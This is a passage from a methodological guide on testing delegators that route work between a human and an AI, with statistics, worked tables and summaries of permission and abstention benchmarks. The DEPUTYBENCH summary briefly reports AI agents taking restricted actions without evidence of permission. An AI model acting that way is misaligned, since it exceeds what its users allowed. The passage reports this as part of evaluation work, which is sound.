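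Randomizing the order of cases, as Jabbour and colleagues did for the AI-assisted patients, stops an early error from always affecting the same later cases, but the error can still affect the person who saw it. To measure that effect, the tester can randomly give some participants their first AI error on the second case and others on the eighth, then compare their choices on cases three to seven, which are the same for everyone and have no AI errors. If the first group sends many more of these cases to the human, a single average for all participants would hide how much their choices depended on when they first saw an error.

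### Telling participants afterward

People who know that a study is about AI mistakes will look for them. Jabbour and colleagues told their clinicians only that some details of the study's purpose were being withheld. When the session ends, the tester should explain which outputs were wrong and whether the errors were real, scripted or inserted. Otherwise a nurse might go back to work believing something false about a patient or unfairly distrusting a real product.

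Before explaining the experiment, the tester should ask participants what they thought of the AI and whether they suspected that someone had planted errors. Removing everyone who suspected this would bias the results, because people who notice planted errors may also be the ones who notice real errors. The tester can report the results with and without them. If participants work together, as nurses on one ward do, the full explanation should wait until the last of them has finished.

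## Checking what the delegator's choice depends on

A delegator can score well on accurately labeled cases without learning anything useful about the clerk or the AI. Suppose the tester takes the human-only emails from the shop's archive and pays contractors to write the AI-only ones. The archived emails all contain an order number, but the contractors forget to include one. A delegator that sends every email with an order number to the clerk would choose correctly in all 30 cases where the choice matters. In the shop, where nearly every email has an order number, the same rule would send almost all of them to the clerk.

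The order number is an accidental cue, because it predicts who will fail in this test set but not elsewhere. Removing every cue would ruin the test, however, because if nothing the manager can see distinguishes human-only emails from AI-only ones, she can only guess, and her score measures luck. A fair case needs a cue that would also predict failure outside the test, such as the fog in the driving simulator or a photograph attached to a refund request.

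### What an imperfect cue is worth

In the first section's example, the photograph pointed to the right party in 24 of the 30 cases (80%) where only one party succeeds, which allowed 84 successes. A weaker cue may allow no improvement. The table compares two cues that each suggest either the human or the AI, and each cue is as reliable in human-only cases as in AI-only cases.

| Cue is right | Cue suggests | Human-only cases | AI-only cases | Better choice | Successes |
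|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | Human | 8 | 4 | Human | 8 |
| 80% of the time | AI | 2 | 16 | AI | 16 |
| 60% of the time | Human | 6 | 8 | AI | 8 |
| 60% of the time | AI | 4 | 12 | AI | 12 |

Adding the 60 both-succeed cases gives 84 successes with the better cue and 80 with the weaker one. Even when the weaker cue suggests the human, the AI is the better choice, because there are eight AI-only cases and six human-only cases. A manager who followed this cue would get 78 requests right, two fewer than if she sent everything to the AI. In this set of cases, following a cue is better than always choosing the AI only if the cue is right more than two-thirds of the time.

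The perfect delegator's 90 is therefore the wrong target when the cue is weak. The best possible score is 84 with the 80% cue and 80 with the 60% cue. A manager who scores 83 with the 80% cue has gained three of the four extra successes possible with that cue.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a similar target for people who work with AI recommendations. It compares the best expected score of a rational decision-maker who has the participant's information with the score of one who lacks it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information available at the time. Its ideal decision-maker sees both the human's judgment and the AI's prediction. A delegator chooses before either exists, so the tester has to leave both out when calculating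 the target.

With several cues, the tester can group the cases that look the same to the delegator, pick the party with more successes in each group, and add up those successes. This fails if the groups are too small. If every email forms its own group, the tester just picks a party that succeeded on each email, whenever there is one, and gets 90 again. To avoid this, the tester can again use half of the cases to choose the better party and the other half to count successes. Some cues will turn out to be worthless, as the AI's confidence scores were for Xu and colleagues' deception-detection questions.

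### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which cue a delegator uses, the tester can build matched pairs. A matched pair is two paired test cases whose tasks differ in only one feature. In the shop, the tester could prepare one email with and without a photograph, then have the clerk and the AI do both versions in solo runs. If only the clerk succeeds with the photograph and only the AI succeeds without it, a good manager should choose the clerk for the first version and the AI for the second. A manager who always picks the AI will be right on half of the versions, but never on both versions of the same email.

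*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) used this idea to test language models and counted a model as consistent only if it was right on every version in a set. *ResidualAuth* (2026) applied the same rule to permission decisions, so a system that always allows or always denies requests gets no credit.

Adding more ordinary cases can't replace the pairs. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to share a camera's video stream, with and without the resident's consent. If every request in a test has consent, a system that checks for it and one that doesn't can produce identical results. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the request, the policy and the effect fixed and changes only the evidence of permission, so a system can't pass by blocking all refunds.

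The tester can also hide a cue or change details that shouldn't matter. Zhao and Lin (2026) did both in *DEPUTYBENCH*, which tests AI agents on simulated office tasks. In one part of the study, six models did 28 tasks in several versions. Some versions reversed the fact that decided whether the agent had permission, some hid it, and others changed irrelevant details such as names and the order of records. The irrelevant changes lowered the share of pairs the models handled correctly by only one percentage point on average.

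Hiding the evidence had a larger effect. On the 27 tasks used for this comparison, the models took a restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the evidence was missing and in 3.5% when the records showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken without evidence. Without those tasks, the gap shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

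Hiding a cue from the delegator can reveal whether they are using another one. Suppose the tester stops showing the manager which emails have photographs but still gives the photographs to the clerk and the AI, so their outcomes don't change. If the manager's score stays at 84 instead of falling to 80 or lower, she is probably using a cue the tester didn't intend.

Matched pairs can make a cue look more reliable than it is. If the tester keeps only pairs in which the photograph changes who succeeds, the photograph will predict the right party every time in the test but only 80% of the time in the shop. The tester should use matched pairs to see which cues affect the delegator's choices, and ordinary cases to measure how much those cues improve the delegator's score.

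### A keyword rule that beat eight models

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, used matched pairs to test when AI agents should check with the user before acting. Each of the 156 short scenarios proposes an action, and a model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. The 48 matched pairs vary four features, with 12 pairs for each:

- whether the user requested the action
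- how costly a mistake would be
- whether the user can undo the action
- whether other people will see the result

In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move an image to the trash or to delete it permanently.

Ten models judged every scenario five times. For comparison, Pochampally used the majority opinion of three computer science students, where they had one. He also wrote a simple keyword rule. It returns "ask for information" if the text contains one of 15 phrases, "ask for permission" if one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction, and "act" otherwise.

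The keyword rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while each model's rate of acting changed in the expected direction in 22 to 34 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, at 73.4%, but making a mistake more serious didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 relevant pairs.

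Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that agreement scores can mislead, so its 69.1% agreement doesn't measure how well keywords would work on new scenarios. The students' answers explain how the rule could ignore most of the changes and still agree with them so often. In the 44 pairs where both versions had a majority opinion, the number of scenarios in which the majority would act differed by only three between the two sets of versions. A rule could therefore give both versions the same answer and still match the majority on most of them. People testing delegation face the same problem if they assume that a change reverses the right choice without checking it in solo runs.

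A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary either how serious a mistake would be or whether the user could undo an action also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of more serious mistakes on how often GPT-5.6 Sol acted fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 65 points to 100. The new figures are rough because only 11 pairs remained for the two features together.

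All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% on the same 48 scenarios. The tool version also hid the proposed action and didn't mention permission, so the cause is unclear. Even rewording the question or reordering the answers changed how often models chose to act, by up to 52.5 points for one model. A delegation test should therefore have the delegator assign the tasks itself, and should vary whether "human" or "AI" comes first in the list of choices.

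DelegationBench tests when an agent should seek permission, using the opinion of three students as the standard. It doesn't test the choice between a human and an AI, since a user who approves a deletion doesn't carry it out. The benchmark also doesn't establish whether a person or an AI would succeed at any of the tasks, so a tester couldn't use it to sort them into the four kinds of case.

### Pairs with a built-in reason to stop

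*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the right answer into each task instead of asking annotators to choose it. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should complete the task. The other version has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a broken tool or a meeting time that conflicts with the calendar.

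An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random gets at most 25% right on average. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini did better than Claude on tasks it should have completed (90.5% against 76.5%) but worse on those it should have stopped (65.4% against 79.0%). A delegation test should likewise report human-only and AI-only cases separately, alongside the share of pairs the delegator gets right.

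Liu and colleagues also recorded when each reason to stop becomes visible. In 166 pairs, the agent can find the reason in the instruction or the list of tools, but in the other 97 it has to start using the tools first. A delegator that chooses before the work begins can't use a reason that appears later, so the tester shouldn't count that reason when calculating the delegator's best possible score. The tester can also use this record to distinguish agents that missed the reason from agents that saw it and ignored it. In the 97 pairs where the reason appears later, agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop.

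The benchmark has no human results, and stopping a task is different from handing it to someone else. If a user asks for "the patient's record" without naming the patient, a human assistant couldn't choose the right record either, so in a delegation test this would be a case where both the AI and the human fail.

### Checks a designer can run

Before testing a delegator, the designer should score some very simple rules on the test set, such as always choosing the human, always choosing the AI, tossing a coin, or choosing by one feature like the length of the email. If a rule based on an irrelevant feature scores above 80 in the shop example, the test set may contain an accidental cue. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found this kind of problem in models trained to recognize questions they couldn't answer about a scene. The models relied on particular words in the question, such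 as "who", and gave the same answer to a question even when the scene changed.

Fixed rules also help the designer recognize a delegator that no longer distinguishes between cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared models with rules that always abstained, never abstained or abstained at random. In one test, a model's confidence scores were so close together that the best cutoff made it abstain every time. A delegator with the same problem might send every email to the AI.

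A designer who tries many rules will find some that work by luck. Suppose the designer tests 50 irrelevant features, each of which assigns the 30 cases that matter as if by coin toss. If the features are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one appears to beat always choosing the AI. The designer should therefore use half the cases to look for rules and the other half to test the best ones.

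An accidental cue may also accompany a real one. If emails with several complaints are usually long, a delegator may be responding to their length. The designer can add short emails with several complaints and long emails with only one, then measure the outcomes again. Pochampally used this method to separate risky wording from risky consequences. One set of scenarios combined each wording, "permanently delete" or "remove", with each target, a disposable file or a student's thesis. In a similar set about changing code, the consequences shifted the rate at which models acted by 94 points on average, while the wording shifted it by only six.

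Someone who didn't write the matched pairs can audit them by listing every difference between the two versions, without knowing which difference the designer intended. The designer then rewrites any pair with a second difference that could affect the outcome and repeats the solo runs on both versions. Liu and colleagues asked three people to check a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

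If a delegator ignores a useful cue, the designer can state the rule, for example by telling the manager that the clerk does better on emails with photographs. Three of Pochampally's models were at least 97% accurate with instructions that gave an explicit rule for when to act. If the manager's score rises after she hears the rule, she probably hadn't discovered it herself. If the score stays the same, she may not trust the rule or may have trouble applying it.

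The designer should also test the delegator on a cause of failure it hasn't seen before. Liu and colleagues found that models handled 67% of pairs correctly on average when the agent lacked a suitable tool, but only 28% when the evidence conflicted. A delegator's average score on familiar causes may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle a new one, although their study didn't test this by holding causes back. Suppose the shop's AI struggles with sarcasm, multiple complaints and forged receipts. The designer could let the manager learn from examples of the first two and test her on the third, then repeat the test with new managers and a different cause held back.

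The designer needs to calculate the best possible score separately for each new cause, because emails with forged receipts may look the same as other emails when the manager chooses.

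## Choosing the mix of cases and scoring the choices

If a tester draws 40 emails at random from the refund shop's archive, only about four will be human-only cases, and one lucky guess would change the manager's success rate on those four by 25 percentage points. About 28 more will be both-succeed or both-fail cases, where her choice doesn't affect the outcome. Testers therefore often enrich the set by including more human-only and AI-only cases than the delegator would meet in real use. If the 40 emails include ten of each of the four kinds, the manager makes 20 choices that matter instead of about 12.

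*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* examines an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan that had too few such cases. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was consistently better at this than they were. Even the best possible use of both judgments would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly show whether people knew when to trust the AI.

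Enrichment makes good and bad choices easier to see, but the overall score on an enriched set doesn't predict how often the team will succeed in the shop.

### A ranking that reverses

Hypothetical delegator X sends 50% of human-only cases to the human and 95% of AI-only cases to the AI. Hypothetical delegator Y sends 90% of human-only cases to the human and 70% of AI-only cases to the AI. The table applies the team-success identity from the first section to both delegators on two case mixes. Each mix is written as the shares of both-succeed, human-only, AI-only and both-fail cases, in that order.

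| Delegator | Equal shares (25, 25, 25, 25) | The shop's shares (60, 10, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the human | 50% | 70% |
| Always the AI | 50% | 80% |
| Coin toss, on average | 50% | 75% |
| X | 61.25% | 84% |
| Y | 65% | 83% |
| Perfect | 75% | 90% |

With equal shares, X scores 61.25 (25 + 12.5 + 23.75) and Y scores 65 (25 + 22.5 + 17.5). With the shop's shares, X scores 84 (60 + 5 + 19) and Y scores 83 (60 + 9 + 14). Y is 40 points better on human-only cases and 25 points worse on AI-only cases, so X scores higher whenever AI-only cases are more than 1.6 times as common as human-only cases, and in the shop they are twice as common.

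Among the questions Xu and colleagues tested, AI-only cases were about three times as common. With that case mix, X would score 72.0%. Y, which won the enriched test, would score 68.6%, slightly less than the 68.9% the AI reached alone without a delegator.

Anyone reporting a delegator's score should therefore include the other four rows of the table, calculated for the same case mix. With equal shares, X beats the AI by 11.25 points, but in the shop it does so by only 4. Pochampally includes two fixed rules of this kind. An agent that always acts would agree with his annotators on 46.3% of scenarios, and one that always asks permission would agree on 47.7%. The lowest-scoring model agreed on 50.6%, only about three points more than always asking permission, even with five judgments of each scenario.

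### Reweighting to a stated case mix

To estimate a score for real use, the tester weights each case by its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the test. If an enriched set has 100 cases of each kind, the shop's weights are 60/25 = 2.4 for both-succeed cases, 0.8 for AI-only cases, and 0.4 for human-only and both-fail cases. Y's successes on 100 both-succeed, 90 human-only and 70 AI-only cases then have a weighted total of 100 × 2.4 + 90 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.8 = 332 out of 400, or 83%.

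The tester must estimate the shares from emails that nobody selected for their outcomes, with both parties handling each email alone. Small errors in these shares can matter. If human-only cases make up 12.5% of the shop's emails instead of 10%, and AI-only cases still make up 20%, X and Y tie. A random sample of 300 emails would put the human-only share at 10%, give or take 3.4 points, which is too imprecise to tell which delegator is better. The tester can therefore report scores for several plausible case mixes.

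Reweighting also assumes that the human-only cases in the test are as easy to recognize as those in the shop. If contractors wrote them with obvious clues, the manager's 90% success rate on them won't carry over.

The delegator must also choose the same way whatever the mix of cases. Feedback during the test can mislead her, as it can with planted errors. If the test has equal shares of each kind of case, a manager who gets feedback would conclude that the clerk and the AI are equally good. Weighting can't then recover the choices she would have made at work, so it helps to tell her the real success rates at the start and withhold feedback until the end.

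### Error rates and costs

A delegator can make two kinds of avoidable error, and each needs its own rate. The first is the share of human-only cases sent to the AI, which is 50% for X and 10% for Y. The second is the share of AI-only cases sent to the human, which is 5% for X and 30% for Y. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses two similar rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for advice. One is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI is wrong, and the other is how often they switch from a wrong answer when the AI is right.

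The avoidable-failure rate combines the two errors:

avoidable-failure rate = (share of human-only cases × fraction of these sent to the AI) + (share of AI-only cases × fraction of these sent to the human)

In the shop, this is 5% + 1% = 6% for X and 1% + 6% = 7% for Y, which is how far each falls short of the perfect delegator's 90%. Dividing by only the 30 cases where the choice matters gives 20% and 23%, so testers should state which cases they count.

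These rates weight every failure equally. Suppose that when the AI mishandles a human-only email, it usually refuses a valid claim and the shop loses £50 of future business. When the clerk mishandles an AI-only email, he usually overpays by £10. Per 100 emails, X's avoidable failures cost 5 × £50 + 1 × £10 = £260, and Y's cost 1 × £50 + 6 × £10 = £110. Y has more failures but costs the shop less, and this holds whenever a failure on a human-only email costs more than 1.25 times as much as one on an AI-only email.

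In general, the expected loss per case is

expected loss = Σ (share of cases with this outcome × cost of this outcome)

where the sum covers every combination of kind of case and chosen party. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, use a formula of this type with separate losses for the human and the AI. Both-fail cases add the same amount for every delegator only if a failure costs the same whoever makes it.

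Costs also change which choice is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give the example of a person who loses 100 points if caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 if they carry one on a dry day. That person should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one-third. Similarly, the shop manager should choose the clerk whenever the chance that an email is human-only is more than a fifth of the chance that it is AI-only. She needs to know the costs before the test, or she will lose marks for maximizing the number of correct refunds.

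### How many cases a test needs

Each error rate depends only on cases of one kind, so the number of human-only cases usually limits the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty in a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 human-only cases. If 8.9% of tasks are human-only, as in Xu and colleagues' test questions, the tester has to run both parties on roughly 1,080 unselected items to find them. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the requirement to 384 human-only cases, which takes about 4,300 items.

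Measuring a delegator's success rate to a given margin of error takes fewer cases when the rate is far from 50%. At a success rate of 90%, 96 cases give a margin of 6 percentage points.

A language model acting as the delegator may also choose differently each time it sees the same case. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs per case reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

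### Comparing two delegators on the same cases

Giving both delegators the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because neither can score higher by getting an easier set. McNemar's test uses only the cases where one delegator chose the right party and the other didn't. Suppose X and Y each assign the enriched set of 400 emails. On 200 of them, both parties succeed or both fail, so the choice of party doesn't affect the outcome. The results for the other 200 are as follows.

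| | Both right | Only X right | Only Y right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (100) | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| AI-only (100) | 67 | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 112 | 33 | 48 | 7 |

The test statistic is the squared difference between the two middle counts, divided by their sum. For the whole set, it is (48 − 33)² / (48 + 33) = 2.8. If the delegators were equally good, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so Y's lead of 15 emails is not statistically significant.

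X and Y perform differently on both kinds of case. The statistic is (45 − 5)² / 50 = 32 on human-only cases and (28 − 3)² / 31 = 20 on AI-only cases. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they nearly cancel out in the total because they are in opposite directions. The tester should therefore run the test on each kind of case separately.

When the delegators disagree on few cases, the tester should calculate the probability exactly. If they disagree on only 12 cases and Y wins nine of them, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

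Miller also recommends taking the difference on each question for scores in general, and calculating the uncertainty from those differences. For the overall scores of X and Y on the 400 emails, this gives a margin of 4.4 points, compared with 6.7 if the scores are treated as coming from different emails. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons of language models can use this method to detect differences several times smaller, particularly when each model answers every question repeatedly.

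These results don't show which delegator is better for the shop, because after reweighting, X leads by only one point, with a margin of error of about 2.3. By Miller's sample-size formula, a tester needs about 1,040 cases of each kind that matters to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point lead. Finding that many human-only emails would take solo runs on more than 10,000 emails. The tester would probably learn more by finding out what each kind of failure costs the shop.

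### Variants of one scenario

The sample sizes above assume independent cases. A tester who needs 96 human-only cases might write 12 scenarios and make eight versions of each by changing the names, products and wording. If the manager treats all eight versions of a scenario alike, she has made only 12 independent choices, and the margin of error is 28 points instead of 10. If her choices on versions of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 96 cases give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the margin is 21 points.

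Miller found effects of this size in real tests. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for related questions. For 250 math questions, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small; at 50%, the correct error bar is twice as long as the reported one.

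The remedy is to resample whole scenarios. The tester draws 12 scenarios at random from the 12, allowing repeats, includes every version of each one drawn, and recalculates the score. After the tester repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases of a question this way, and Pochampally resamples whole matched pairs. But his 12 pairs for each feature come from only three families of scenario, so pairs from one family may still resemble each other. He advises readers to treat the results for each feature as specific to the situations he wrote.

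Human delegators add another source of dependence. If 20 managers each assign the same 40 emails, the test has 800 choices but only 20 people, some of whom may distrust AI on every email. The tester should resample managers as well as scenarios.

### What both-succeed and both-fail cases are for

A test made up only of cases where just the person or just the AI succeeds would not measure the human effort wasted on cases the AI would have handled just as well. Suppose the shop has 60 emails that either the clerk or the AI would handle successfully, and X gives the clerk 3 of them while Y gives him 30. All 60 succeed either way, but Y makes 27 more needless handovers.

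If X sends the clerk 10 of every 100 emails in total and Y sends him 50, and each email he handles costs £2 more than one the AI handles, Y spends £80 more than X. That reduces Y's £150 advantage in avoidable losses to £70.

Palomba and colleagues object to judging these systems only by the team's final accuracy, and their alternative shows the same waste. They score the effect of sending a case to the human as 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the AI would be right, and 0 otherwise. For the 10 emails X sends to the clerk, the effects add up to 5 − 1 = 4, an average gain of 40 percentage points over the AI. For the 50 emails Y sends, they add up to 9 − 6 = 3, an average gain of 6 points. Y sends the clerk more of the emails that need the clerk, but also many more that don't.

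When control can change during a task, the number of changes matters too. In the setup with fog for both drivers and a color-blind AI, the delegator that Fuchs and colleagues trained averaged 30.6 lasting changes of driver per drive at the T-intersection, even though either driver would have got through alone. It made none at the four-way intersection. The researchers suggest that a future version of their scoring could penalize these changes as well as reversals.

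Cases where both parties fail become useful when the delegator has a third choice. In the driving study, the delegator had to choose between two drivers who would both crash, so its choice couldn't show whether it recognized the danger. A tester could add an option to pull over or, in the shop, to hold an email for a senior manager.

The score should then include the share of both-fail cases the delegator holds and the share of other cases it holds. Suppose a delegator holds 8 of the shop's 10 both-fail emails and 9 of the other 90. The senior manager has 17 emails to read, and both parties would have failed on 8 of them. A delegator that holds everything catches all 10 both-fail emails, but the senior manager has to read all 100.

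The tester must plan for enough of these cases, because with only ten, the margin of error on a 50% rate is 31 percentage points. In Pochampally's benchmark, a majority of annotators chose to ask for missing information in only eight scenarios and to refuse in only one, which is too few to rank ten models on either response.

### Separating poor reliance from poor information

A manager may score badly because she uses the AI too much or too little overall, because she uses it on the wrong emails, or because nothing she can see predicts who will fail. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these causes by comparing her score with several reference scores. For delegation, those reference scores should again be based only on the information she has before she chooses.

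In the earlier example, a photograph points to the right party in 80% of the cases that matter, so the best attainable score is 84. If the manager sends the clerk just 6 of the 30 emails where only one party would succeed, and 3 of those 6 are human-only, she scores 60 + 3 + 17 = 80, the same as always using the AI.

Imagine a manager who also sends the clerk six of those emails but makes the best use of the photographs. She picks only emails with a photograph, two-thirds of which are human-only, so she scores 60 + 4 + 18 = 82 on average. The real manager's shortfall from a perfect score of 90 breaks down as follows.

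| Step | Successes lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 84 | 6 | The cue doesn't identify every case |
| 84 to 82 | 2 | She uses the clerk too rarely |
| 82 to 80 | 2 | She gives the clerk the wrong emails |

The framework calls the second loss reliance loss and the third discrimination loss. It divides each by the most that good choices could add to the better party's score when working alone, here 84 − 80 = 4, so each loss is 50%. Telling the manager how often the clerk and the AI succeed might reduce the reliance loss, and pointing out that photographs matter might reduce the discrimination loss. However, the framework's designers expect that a remedy for one will often affect the other.

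The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions. The original study suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis also found that people relied on it too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI, so simply making people more skeptical would probably not have helped much.

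In a study where people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, asking them to decide before seeing the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. A tester who looked only at total scores would have missed both changes.

When every case is unique, the framework gives an upper and a lower limit for the best attainable score. The upper limit is too high because it is calculated with every case as its own group. The lower limit comes from grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases left out of the grouping.

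It is hard to list everything a human manager knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses people's unaided decisions as an approximate record of the information they used. Guo and colleagues similarly ask how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with a person's decisions plus some extra information than with the decisions alone. An ideal decision-maker could achieve at most 80 successes using only the manager's choices, and 84 using only the photographs. Adding the photographs to her choices would therefore gain at least four successes. It would gain nothing if she had already used the photographs fully, so she has left useful information unused.

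The same reasoning applies to changes in the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a more accurate AI may add little if it improves only where the human already had the necessary information. Suppose an upgrade raises the shop AI's success rate from 80% to 85%. A perfect delegator still gets 90 emails right if the five newly solved emails were human-only cases, but 95 if they were both-fail cases.

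## What records of real use can and cannot show

After a year, the refund shop has a log of thousands of emails that the clerk or the AI answered. The failures in this log are real, but it has the gap described in the first section, because it contains only the chosen party's decision on each email.

### What the log leaves out

When the AI answers an email, the log may not show what the clerk would have decided or what the correct decision was. Suppose the AI refuses a refund for a heater that the customer says arrived broken. If the customer gives up without complaining, the shop never finds out whether the heater arrived broken.

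Researchers call such gaps selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives bail as an example. If a judge jails a person until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed another crime if released.

Having the clerk and the AI each handle the old emails alone can supply their missing decisions, but the correct decision may be impossible to determine if the customer has thrown the heater away.

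### When routing makes the better party look worse

The success rates in the log can mislead too. Imagine 1,000 emails, half short and half long. The long ones are harder for both parties. The manager gives the clerk most of the short emails and the AI most of the long ones, because the AI reads faster.

| | Clerk | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short emails handled | 360 of 400 right (90%) | 95 of 100 right (95%) |
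| Long emails handled | 50 of 100 right (50%) | 260 of 400 right (65%) |
| All emails handled | 410 of 500 right (82%) | 355 of 500 right (71%) |
| If given all 1,000 emails | 700 right (70%) | 800 right (80%) |

The AI does better than the clerk on both lengths, and would do 10 points better overall if each handled everything. In the log, however, the clerk looks 11 points better than the AI.

The tester can correct this by reweighting the short and long emails to their true shares. That works only if length is the sole reason one party's emails were harder. If the manager also gave the AI the customers who had shouted at her on the phone, and the calls aren't recorded in the log, the tester can't correct for that difference. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty with judges, who may see information that isn't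 in the data.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when no hidden information influenced the decisions. If the manager had sent every long email to the AI, for example, the log would contain no results for the clerk on long emails, and reweighting the other results could not replace them. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts decide consistently. In a delegation test, this could hide the human failures the tester is looking for. If the tester treats a decision as correct because all the clerks agree on it, any email they would all get wrong counts as a human success.

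### Letting both parties judge every case

The most direct way to get the missing decisions is to have both parties decide every case and act on only one decision. Palomba and colleagues analyze a version that takes less human work, in which the AI decides every case but people decide only the cases sent to them. If the correct answers are known, the tester can calculate exactly what the human added on each of those cases.

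In the hate-speech data, sending people the 10% of posts that the delegator ranked as most in need of a human raised accuracy on those posts by about 30 points. The AI still handled the other 90%, so overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points. On chest X-rays, sending 20% of cases to people raised accuracy on those cases by 26 points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance.

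This version still misses some avoidable failures. Delegator X in the previous section sends the clerk 10 of the shop's 100 emails, and running the AI silently on those 10 shows which kind of case each one is. Of the 90 emails the AI answers, it gets 14 wrong. Five of the 14 are human-only cases, but the shop can't tell which five, or even that there are any. To find them, the tester can give the clerk the 14 failed emails, mixed with some the AI got right so that he doesn't know which are which.

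Breast screening offers fuller records, because two people read each mammogram in the UK's national program. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google AI system on old mammograms from 115,973 women and compared its decisions with the human readers'. They counted the 2,001 cancers that doctors found within 39 months, 876 of which the original screening had found. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Among the other women, the AI wrongly flagged 5.7% and the first reader 4.8%.

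The long follow-up matters because of selective labels. If we count only the cancers found at the original screening, the human team found all of them by definition, and the AI found 91.3%. Counting later cancers too puts the AI ahead, but may also give it credit for lucky guesses. When the AI flagged a woman whose cancer was found before her next screening, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time and the exact spot only 58% of the time.

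Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. On the same women, the human-AI pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the human readers had found. In four of the five screening services, however, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so second readers' decisions were usually not made independently. The first reader's decision is therefore the better choice for the human half of a paired case.

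A study can also follow up on cases that only the AI flagged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set limit, a consensus meeting discussed the case even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A cancer that only the AI flagged could therefore be recorded as detected. Cancers that the radiologists and the AI all missed would still go undetected until later.

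### Assigning some cases at random

If the manager sends a random tenth of the emails to the clerk, regardless of her own judgment about them, those emails will on average be no harder than the rest. Running the AI silently on the same emails gives both outcomes for each one, so the tester can estimate the shares of all four kinds of case. With 1,000 emails, this produces 100 complete pairs. If 10% of those pairs are human-only cases, the margin of error on that share is about 6 percentage points.

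When the AI can't run silently, perhaps because the supplier charges for every answer, the tester can toss a coin for each email and let only the chosen party answer it. This gives a fair success rate for each party, but two success rates don't determine how many cases of each kind there are.

The coin tosses let the tester score any delegator, including one the shop has never used. Over 1,000 emails, delegator X would have made the same choice as the coin about 500 times. The success rate on those 500 emails is an estimate of X's success rate on all 1,000, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

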